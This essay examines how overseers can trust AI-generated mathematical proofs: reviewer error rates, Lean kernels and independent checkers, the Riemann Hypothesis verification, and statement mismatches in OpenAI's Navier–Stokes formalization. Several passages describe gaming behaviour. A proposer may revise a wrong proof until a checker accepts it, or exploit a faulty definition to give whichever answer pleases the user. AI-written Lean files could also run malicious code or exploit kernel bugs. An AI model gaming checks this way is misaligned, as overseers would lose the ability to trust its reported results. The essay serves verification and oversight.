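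If all 105 were correct, the yield would be over half, but no expert checked them. Aletheia's answers had also passed an AI check before people found two thirds of them flawed. The models here are considerably newer and may not have the same failure rate, and the study deliberately makes no claim about correctness. It does show that many of the successes were easy. A model classified about 60 percent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Some seemed to exploit a condition the conjecture's author had left out, and one model labelled its single-point graph a "literal counterexample".

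The largest set of proposals came from OpenAI, which on 6 October 2026 published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, all from one unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Most of the results took a single prompt, according to the newsletter thezvi. If each family corresponds to one problem, about 9 percent of the problems led to a published claim. The share that led to a correct result could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, or lower, because some of the published ones may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI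 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated the main argument of one and a construction the other two had taken from it. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the problem, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but a later Infobae report, from 29 November, credits outside experts. That report also mentions other manuscripts with flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

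Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4 percent, but it counts only the errors people have found, and few people have looked at most of the manuscripts. thezvi argues that the proofs must be fairly reliable because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake. That argument has some force for the famous problems but less for the rest of the collection. Kevin Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts near his own field of number theory, and only seven seemed relevant to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean code.

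The newest counts, from November, measure how much of the release comes with formal proofs, not how many results outsiders have confirmed. Buzzard wrote on Xena on 12 November that around 45 percent of the papers had some Lean code. He counted 290 theorems with such code, but for about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 250 with a machine-checkable version of the main claim, roughly a third of the release. Infobae reported on 29 November that 42 percent of the main results had formal proofs. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the Lean proofs to fail, but wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet systematically done the tests that would justify relying on them.

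| Test | Problems | Answers put forward | Accepted | Who accepted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 | 212 | 13 | Human mathematicians |
| *First Proof*, second round (Abouzaid and colleagues) | 10, each given to 4 systems | 39 | 17 | Expert referees |
| *First Proof*, third round (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*) | 10, each given to 5 systems | At most 45 | 23 | Expert referees |
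| Jenne and colleagues | 200 | 125 | About 105 | The same model |
| OpenAI's October release (International Business Times) | About 4,000 | 722 manuscripts in 372 families | No count | Lean for under half; readers for some |

### Trust after review

An overseer who has to act on a claim needs a different number from any in the table: the chance that a claim is correct, given that a reviewer has accepted it. Three quantities determine it. Let p be the share of correct proposals among those the reviewer sees, s the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct one, and f the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong one. Then

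P(correct given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The numerator is the share of all proposals that are correct and accepted. The denominator adds the ones that are wrong and accepted.

Aletheia's graded answers were correct and to the point 6.5 percent of the time (p = 0.065). At that rate, 1,000 proposals would include 65 correct ones and 935 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts 95 percent of correct proofs (s = 0.95) and 5 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.05) would accept about 62 of the correct proposals and 47 of the wrong ones. An accepted claim would then be correct with probability 62/109, or about 0.57, even though the reviewer judges 95 percent of proofs correctly. With the 44 percent pass rate of the second *First Proof* round, the same reviewer would reach about 0.94, because fewer of the proposals would be wrong.

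If two such reviewers read every proposal, make their mistakes independently, and must both accept, the chance that a wrong proof gets through falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, while the chance that a correct one gets through falls only to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Of the 1,000 proposals, about 59 correct ones and 2 wrong ones are accepted, and the probability that an accepted claim is correct rises to about 0.96. This requires a second reading and loses a few more correct results.

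This improvement depends almost entirely on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If half of the wrong proofs that fool one reviewer would also fool the other, the chance that a wrong proof gets past both is 0.025 instead of 0.0025, and the probability drops to about 0.72. There is good reason to expect some overlap like this, because reviewers in the same field learned from the same books and skip the same steps as standard. Some mistakes are also harder to spot than others, and a plausible gap at the hardest point of a proof may fool everybody. Reviewers may also talk to each other, or know that a respected colleague has already accepted the proof.

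Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Erdős problem 1051, which relied at one step on "standard comparison theorems" without proving them. Four accepted the step as standard, and the fifth thought it was too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team published the answer from another run of the model instead. In such a case, s and f depend on how much rigor each reader requires.

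Some evidence on shared mistakes comes from AI reviewers, which are easier to test in bulk. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) includes a test of three inexpensive language models on 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems, 94 of which human experts had passed. A majority vote accepted 77 of the 94 good proofs (81.9 percent) and 21 bad ones, so 78.6 percent of the accepted proofs were good. When all three models had to agree, they accepted 55 good proofs (58.5 percent) and 7 bad ones, which raised the share of accepted proofs that were good to 88.7 percent.

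Given how often at least two of the three models agreed on a bad proof, all three would have agreed on about one if their mistakes had been independent, but they agreed on seven. Adding judges helped, but much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Human referees are presumably more varied than three language models, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, and doing so for research proofs would be expensive.

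The proposer can also increase the chance that a wrong proof passes. Suppose an AI system keeps rewriting a wrong proof until a checker with f = 0.05 accepts it. If the checker's mistakes are independent from one version to the next, the chance of acceptance within fourteen tries is over 50 percent. An agent that revises its work until its built-in checker approves is doing something close to this, which may be one reason an AI check leaves so many flawed proofs for people to find. Because this process selects for proofs that persuade the checker, a value of f estimated on ordinary wrong proofs will be too low.

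### A low yield with exact checking, and without it

In the formula, f, the rate at which the check accepts false claims, matters far more than p, the rate at which the proposer is right. If f is zero, every accepted claim is correct, whether the proposer is right half the time or once in a million. This is why it isn't a problem that the Ramanujan Machine discards billions of pairs, or that a program like FunSearch, which scores its constructions automatically, generates mostly useless ones.

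A falling yield makes a human reviewer's acceptance less trustworthy and takes up more reviewing hours. If the reviewer accepts 5% of wrong proofs (f = 0.05) and only 1% of claims are correct (p = 0.01), the probability that an accepted claim is correct is about 0.16. To raise that probability to 0.95 at Aletheia's p of 0.065, the reviewer could accept no more than one wrong proof in about 290, which is hard for anyone reading long proofs on a deadline. The danger arises when a system makes many claims, most of them wrong, and only slow and fallible readers can check them.

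A high yield reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If, for illustration, 98 percent of OpenAI's roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean code were correct, about eight would still be wrong. Nothing in the text would identify them, and other manuscripts might build on them, as two of the withdrawn ones did on the third. Checking with a kernel makes f much smaller for the proof itself, but not for whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

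## Letting a small program check the proof

A referee who accepts one in twenty wrong proofs gives little assurance when most of the proposals are wrong. A proof assistant such as Lean instead checks proofs with a small program, the kernel, that should accept no wrong proofs. A larger layer of software, which nobody has to trust, turns the author's code into elementary logical steps, and the kernel accepts or rejects each one.

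### From source code to elementary steps

Proof assistants use the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and programming. Statements correspond to types and proofs to programs, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains. A type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it is a piece of data of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same mechanical job that a compiler does when it checks that a program doesn't put text where a number belongs.

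Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The theorem states that if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds as well. The proof, after `:=`, takes the second half of h and then the first half. Lean's large layer, the elaborator, expands this shorthand into a longer expression:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => @And.intro q p h.right h.left
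```

`And.intro` builds a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B. Here A is q and B is p, so the kernel checks that `h.right` is a proof of q and that `h.left` is a proof of p. Both are, so the result is a proof of "q and p", which matches the theorem. These checks don't depend on what p and q are about. If the elaborator had passed the halves in the wrong order, the kernel would have rejected the expression, because it would have had a proof of p where the rule requires a proof of q.

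Mathematicians rarely write out steps this small. They use tactics, commands that search for the steps, such as the `norm_num` that did the arithmetic for 8051. Anyone can write a new tactic, and a tactic can be clumsy or full of errors. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that this does no harm because the kernel checks the derivation a tactic generates, not the tactic itself. The kernel's developers deliberately keep it small, and it contains the rules of the logic and very little mathematics. The mathematics is in libraries outside the kernel, such as Mathlib, which contain definitions along with theorems the kernel has already checked.

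The same paper points out that the kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses in the statement. An author who cannot prove some necessary fact can add it to the hypotheses, and Lean will accept the theorem. Readers can see the extra assumption in the statement, but Lean does not warn them that the original theorem did not assume it.

### What drops out, and what remains to be trusted

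Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to the certificates used in cryptography. A person, a tactic or an AI system may search for the proof, and the kernel checks the result by the same rules in each case. An overseer therefore does not need to know who or what found the proof, or how.

The overseer also doesn't have to trust the proof's author to be honest, but only if the overseer takes some care. A Lean file can run other code on the computer that compiles it. Lean's reference manual therefore separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a precaution, not a finding about any particular model. Anyone who relies on such a proof should run checks that the author's code cannot interfere with.

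Even then, four things remain to be trusted:

- The axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Nearly all of Mathlib needs only three: that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that objects become equal when a construction identifies them. An author could add the theorem itself as a fourth axiom and "prove" it in one line, so Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem.
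- The definitions give the words in the statement their meaning.
- The kernel must apply the rules correctly.
- The build is everything underneath: the compiler that produced the kernel, the operating system and the hardware.

Some proofs rely on the build more heavily than others. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) determines the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two three-by-three grids of zeros and ones, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. One version of the proof runs its huge finite calculations as ordinary compiled code, which is between a hundred and a thousand times faster than using the kernel, and Lean accepts the answers without a kernel check. Anyone who relies on that version must also trust Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. Mathlib does not accept such proofs. The paper also describes a version in which the kernel does every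 calculation.

### Buzzard's four questions

In a Xena post on 12 November 2026, five weeks after OpenAI's mass release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask when someone claims that a computer has checked a theorem in Lean. He wrote them mainly for AI-generated code.

To check that a Lean statement matches the informal one, a person who knows both the subject and Lean has to read it. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile, but no proof of it would pass.

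Slips of this kind therefore waste effort but do not mislead anyone. The dangerous slips make a statement easier to prove than the claim it stands for. Buzzard's other example is the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the statement is not false, but much weaker evidence that it is not too easy.

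Checking that the code compiles is harder than it sounds. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

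*Does the code prove that statement?* A headline theorem in the author's files can look right but mean something else, because those files may define a familiar name differently. To prevent this, someone other than the author writes a short file, the challenge, that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. A tool named comparator then checks the author's proof against the challenge. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper, describes the steps. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, checks that its statements match those in the challenge, confirms that it uses only the permitted axioms, and then has two kernels check it. The reader still has to trust the two kernels, the three permitted axioms and the Mathlib definitions in the statements, but can ignore the rest of the author's code, which in this case drew on a large formalization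 by others.

To test whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean, a reviewer can export the proof as plain data, so that none of the author's code runs, and give it to several checkers written by different people.

Anyone can repeat the compiling and checking, which take computers and some patience. Of the four tests, only reading the statement requires someone who understands the claim.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

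On 20 November, eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a function called the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Business Standard, Alpöge said that he had steered the model towards the right approach and that it had surprised him near the end. He published the 17-million-line Lean library but no conventional paper.

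The statement was the easy part to check. It fits on one line, and Loeffler and Stoll's version was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have shaped it to suit his proof. The statement is that for every complex number s, if `riemannZeta s = 0`, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then `s.re = 1 / 2`, meaning that the real part of s is one half. The negative even numbers are the known "trivial" zeros. The statement also excludes 1, where the true function is infinite, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere and Mathlib assigns one there. Experts have already examined the definition of the zeta function, so a number theorist can confirm all this in a few minutes.

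Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had asked OpenAI for its model's failures, tested the rest within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged what had finished by 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted all of them | Finished about 18:17 |
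| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, another separate kernel, on the exported proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, file by file | Accepted all; five needed a higher limit on steps | Finished about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Still running | One thread only |
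| comparator, from start to finish | Statement and axioms passed; kernels still running | Not finished |

Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files used by the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. An altered Mathlib could have given "riemannZeta" some other meaning. The proof used only the three standard axioms. The log covers the hypothesis and four other theorems, including the same statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of related functions.

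One log entry, which is not a failure, records that older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, could not process the proof because it contained a construction they did not support. A checking procedure is sound if false claims cannot pass it, and complete if true claims can. The older versions were incomplete, which caused some delay, but unsoundness would have been far worse because a false claim could have passed.

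On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof and went through Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. Two separate tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, had confirmed that the library proves Mathlib's own statement. Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers had accepted the export. Because the export is inert data, malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have affected these runs.

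The people who issued the certificate have an interest in Lean's reputation, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming assistant from the company whose model helped find the proof. Either fact would be a reason for suspicion in most fields, but it matters much less here because outsiders can repeat the work without asking anyone. Sutherland posted the exported proof, which is 7.7 gigabytes compressed and about 62 gigabytes unpacked, along with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the file. A machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on it. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the probability that something was wrong was "approximately zero".

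Business Standard reports that Alpöge has since called the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", accepted the criticism of its organization and said that much of the material might prove unnecessary. He also explained that a claim of his about a 250,000-page proof had been a joke. None of this affects whether the proof passes. A redundant theorem is still a theorem, and the kernel checks only whether a derivation follows the rules, however badly it is organized. It is hard to imagine a journal referee accepting a paper on the same terms.

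The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has stricter requirements: publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. At the end of November, nobody had published a readable explanation of the argument. The institute's requirements suit a prize, but an overseer who has to act on a result can seldom wait two years.

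### Errors in the kernel

All of this depends on kernels that do not accept false proofs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that new releases of Lean in 2026 fixed soundness bugs that AI systems had found or helped to find. Such a bug is serious because a proof of one false statement can be used to prove any other statement. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this danger a single point of collapse, since thousands of results may depend on the same library and kernel.

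*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists three ways to reduce the risk: keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect, check each proof again with an independent program, and prove that the kernel is correct.

The kernel is small, which helps, but it still has thousands of lines of code, and careful readers had overlooked the bugs. Independent programs are useful for the same reason as a second referee. Hindustan Times reports that Lean's kernel has versions in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. A June 2026 presentation from Lean lists the reference kernel in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself. Since April, a public site called the Lean Kernel Arena has compared independent checkers, which anyone may submit.

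Kernels, like referees, can share mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a kernel has one chance in a thousand of containing a flaw that would let a particular false proof through. Two kernels with unrelated flaws would both fail one time in a million. If a tenth of the flaws in one were also in the other, both would fail about one time in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. DeMillo and Lipton report that independent checkers such as nanoda missed errors in 2026 that Lean's kernel had also missed, and they blame blind spots in a common design. Programmers who work from the same description of the logic, or who read one another's code, can easily make the same mistake. A proposer that searches for flaws would also look for the ones the kernels share.

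A proof of correctness deals with this better than another independent kernel does, because it covers every possible input, not only the proofs somebody has tried. Until recently, such a proof was only a goal. Slides from Radboud University listed eight stages in making Lean trustworthy and placed the project at the fifth in 2024, when the kernel also existed in Lean. A soundness proof for the kernel was the seventh stage. By November 2026, according to the joint statement on the Riemann Hypothesis, con-leche and con-ron both came with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Their verdicts are therefore stronger evidence than those of two more unverified checkers. Anyone relying on them must still trust whatever checked those proofs and the compiler that turned the checkers into running programs.

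The guarantee for con-leche and con-ron is relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the assurance must come from outside. For many theorems, consistency is enough to ensure that a proved theorem is true. If Lean contained a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the theorem were false, some numbers a, b, c and n would violate it. Lean could confirm this by arithmetic and would then have proofs of both the theorem and its opposite, which is impossible if its logic is consistent. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a claim of the same type, one that a single checkable counterexample would refute.

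Of the things that make Lean reliable, Thomas Hales addresses the consistency of its logic most directly. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that he values consistency and reliability most in mathematics. He has long experience of relying on human referees instead. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. After four years a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99 percent certain of the proof, according to Xataka, and Hales then led a project that finished a formal proof in 2014.

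Hales assesses Lean's logic favourably. Lean uses type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in response to the paradox of the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Set theory avoids the paradox by restricting which sets exist, and type theory by making such a set impossible to write down. Hales finds "some reassurance" in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. It showed that ordinary set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and that a version of this type theory can be translated back into set theory with added axioms for very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the strengthened set theory, and would affect mathematicians who don't use Lean. Lean's version of type theory differs in details. According to the Radboud slides, work from 2019, the year of Mario Carneiro's thesis on Lean's type theory,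 gave a full specification and a consistency proof.

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading and criticism. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that formal checking only hides the need for trust. They say that anyone who uses a Lean proof must trust the AI system's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the operating system and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program's code is not enough, because the tools that compile it may be corrupt.

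The objection goes too far in including the model's reasoning, which nobody has to trust because the kernel checks the model's output. The compiler and the operating system do need trust. But when many people run checkers written in different languages on different machines, a corrupt compiler would have to make all of them fail in the same way. The Riemann runs came close to that arrangement. The regress does not end, but each further link is less likely to have failed.

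Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a narrower point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. An overseer is in much the same position, but this authority is unusual because the overseer can rerun it, replace it with a rival program, and read the one line on which everything else depends.

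Checking a Lean proof with additional kernels does not show that it matches the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow compiles, but argue that it does not correspond to the written proof.

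## Checking that the proved statement is the claimed one

A Lean proof can differ from its English counterpart in the theorem it proves or in the argument it uses. A different theorem is the more serious problem for an overseer, because the kernel has then verified something other than the claimed statement. If only the arguments differ, the claimed theorem is still proved, but the kernel has not checked the paper's proof.

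### One word in a definition

A whole number is perfect if it equals the sum of its proper divisors, the divisors smaller than the number itself. The smallest is 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. The ancient Greeks knew four perfect numbers, all even, and whether an odd one exists is among the oldest questions in mathematics. Suppose an AI system announces that one does exist and supplies this invented Lean file:

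```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [IsPerfect]⟩
```

Lean would accept a proof that an odd perfect number exists if the definition of "perfect" required n to equal the sum of `n.divisors`. That set includes n itself, so the definition should use `n.properDivisors` instead. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so 1 counts as an odd perfect number under the faulty definition. A reader who checked only the theorem would find nothing wrong, because its statement matches the claim that some n is odd and perfect.

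The faulty definition would also support the opposite announcement. The divisors of any n above 1 include 1 and n, which add up to more than n, so Lean would accept a proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect. A system could therefore give whichever answer would please its user.

A missing condition can make a false claim provable. Suppose the author instead defines a perfect number as one equal to the sum of its proper divisors, and claims that some perfect number is a multiple of 1,000. The claim is false because Euler proved that every even perfect number is a power of two times a single odd prime, and no such number is a multiple of 1,000. But Lean gives 0 an empty set of divisors, whose sum is 0, so 0 satisfies the definition, and 0 is a multiple of 1,000. Mathlib's definition of a perfect number prevents this by requiring the number to be positive.

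A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Lean would accept a proof that every perfect prime is a multiple of 7, because no prime is perfect. Such a contradiction may be hard to spot among twenty technical hypotheses.

A formal theorem can be true and important but differ from the original claim. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator who starts with "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and mistakenly writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and have Lean proofs, and Lean gives no warning about the swap.

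### Finding a proof and translating one

The word "autoformalization" refers to two tasks, and the criticism of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof depends on the difference between them. In the easier task, someone has already translated the theorem correctly into Lean, and the AI system must find a formal proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. The system succeeds when Lean accepts a proof that adds no axioms and does not use `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. In the harder task, the system must translate a whole text while preserving the meaning of every definition, lemma and proof.

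Finding any formal proof of the theorem, which is easier than faithfully translating the written one, confirms the theorem but doesn't show whether the written proof is correct. The system revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error that cannot be repaired, no faithful translation will pass, so the process can end only with a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They wrote a bad proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the successful compilation as confirmation of the written proof would have accepted a wrong proof.

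The same happens when the original proof is correct. The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a correct proof that the trace of A² is never negative when A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers. Their proof first changed coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped that step and used the fact that, by symmetry, the trace of A² is a sum of squares. This argument is shorter and arguably better, but it is not the one they had asked for.

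### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. It released a written proof and a Lean formalization. According to its code repository, the Lean files formalize "the results presented in" the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages of the paper with the closest Lean theorems. The clearest discrepancy is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join up, and an operation N that measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the result can be when N is undone. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The paper's equation 8.19 is

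‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where Cₘ is a constant that does not depend on F. In the Lean version, the number on the right is m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up F. Undoing N can multiply each wave by as much as its frequency. With four extra derivatives of F, the remaining terms shrink like one over the cube of the frequency, and with five they shrink like one over the fourth power. Both sums are finite, so both estimates can be true. The paper's estimate is stronger because it requires fewer derivatives of F, and the Lean theorem does not establish it.

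The other passage is equation 10.19, a step towards showing that two solutions of the problem must coincide. The equation bounds a quantity that involves the difference between the two solutions' pressures. The paper's bound depends on how large the difference between their velocities is, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper cites a known theorem about the Riesz transform, and the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same transform but needs an extra derivative.

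OpenAI's own model, GPT-6 Astra, found each discrepancy in about three minutes when asked about these passages. Bastounis and colleagues then checked both by hand, which they call delicate and highly time-consuming work. They believe there are more discrepancies and, from a preliminary look, expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

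OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. That is plausible, since a system rewarded only for a proof that compiles need not follow the paper. Anders Hansen, one of the three who found the mismatch, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. If he is right, the theorem is proved, but the proof in the paper remains unchecked.

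This matters most to people who want to use the paper. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the physicist Gregory Eyink thought that no human had completely verified its 166 pages. A reader who uses equation 8.19 elsewhere is relying on an estimate that the kernel never checked.

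OpenAI could ask a model to write a new paper from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that translation, which is the harder job in reverse. They are right, but the new paper would at least start from an argument known to be valid, so a mismatch would be an error in the description rather than the mathematics.

The announcement was also broader than the theorem. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts any one of four statements as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI proved the two in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published material narrows the claim in ways the announcement did not. OpenAI's theorem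 does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed that result only on 20 November. A formal statement that matched OpenAI's theorem exactly could therefore still mislead someone who had read only the headline.

### What no translation program can do

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a completely reliable translator is impossible. Their argument starts from a textbook passage that looks harmless. The author has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks the one numbered e. The author then defines nₑ as the smallest n for which the equation

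pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ, sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark is about a number only if nₑ exists, so a translator has to know whether it does to translate the remark faithfully. To confirm that nₑ exists, somebody must find an n and show that none of the infinitely many combinations of the other variables solves the equation.

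The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Bastounis and colleagues show that with nine or more unknowns x₁ to xₖ, no program can tell for every e whether nₑ exists, even if it could look up the answer to any halting question. They then build harder versions of the passage, each with a longer chain of "there is a number such that for every number there is a number…" in the definition. No program can solve any of these versions in every case, even if it could look up the answers to the one before. This is what they mean by saying that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

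The impossibility theorem rules out a program that, given any text, always returns either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. The same limit would apply to people following a fixed procedure. The theorem doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes gives up, and it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular statement, such as a number theorist reading the one-line Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib. Similarly, Turing showed that no method settles halting for every program, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and exits will stop.

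Bastounis and colleagues conclude that systems which guess and then check with Lean are bound to mistranslate. The theorem supports this for a system that must always answer, but it does not show how often such a system will mistranslate the texts people actually write. Their practical example is more useful. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so nₑ, the smallest n without a solution, does not exist. A carelessly written Lean file can still define nₑ, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The file then gives r the value 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. A reviewer could expose the error by asking for a proof that some n has no solution, because no such proof exists.

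### A line in Mathlib, or thousands of new ones

The proved statement is easy to check when the claim is famous and Mathlib already contains it, as with the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times (2026) nevertheless wrote in late November that nobody beyond the two teams had reported confirming the statement of either the Riemann proof or Alpöge and Buckmaster's new Navier–Stokes proof. This was out of date for the Riemann Hypothesis, since the Lean and Mathlib communities had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement on 21 November. The caution was fair for the Navier–Stokes proof, which also depended on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released.

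The Navier–Stokes problem is an intermediate case. Its formal version has to define a smooth velocity, a pressure, a force and a breakdown. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, part of a public collection separate from Mathlib, has Lean versions of all four of Clay's statements, which were public by May 2026, months before OpenAI's announcement. An overseer can compare a new proof's theorem with these, although fewer people have examined them than have examined Mathlib.

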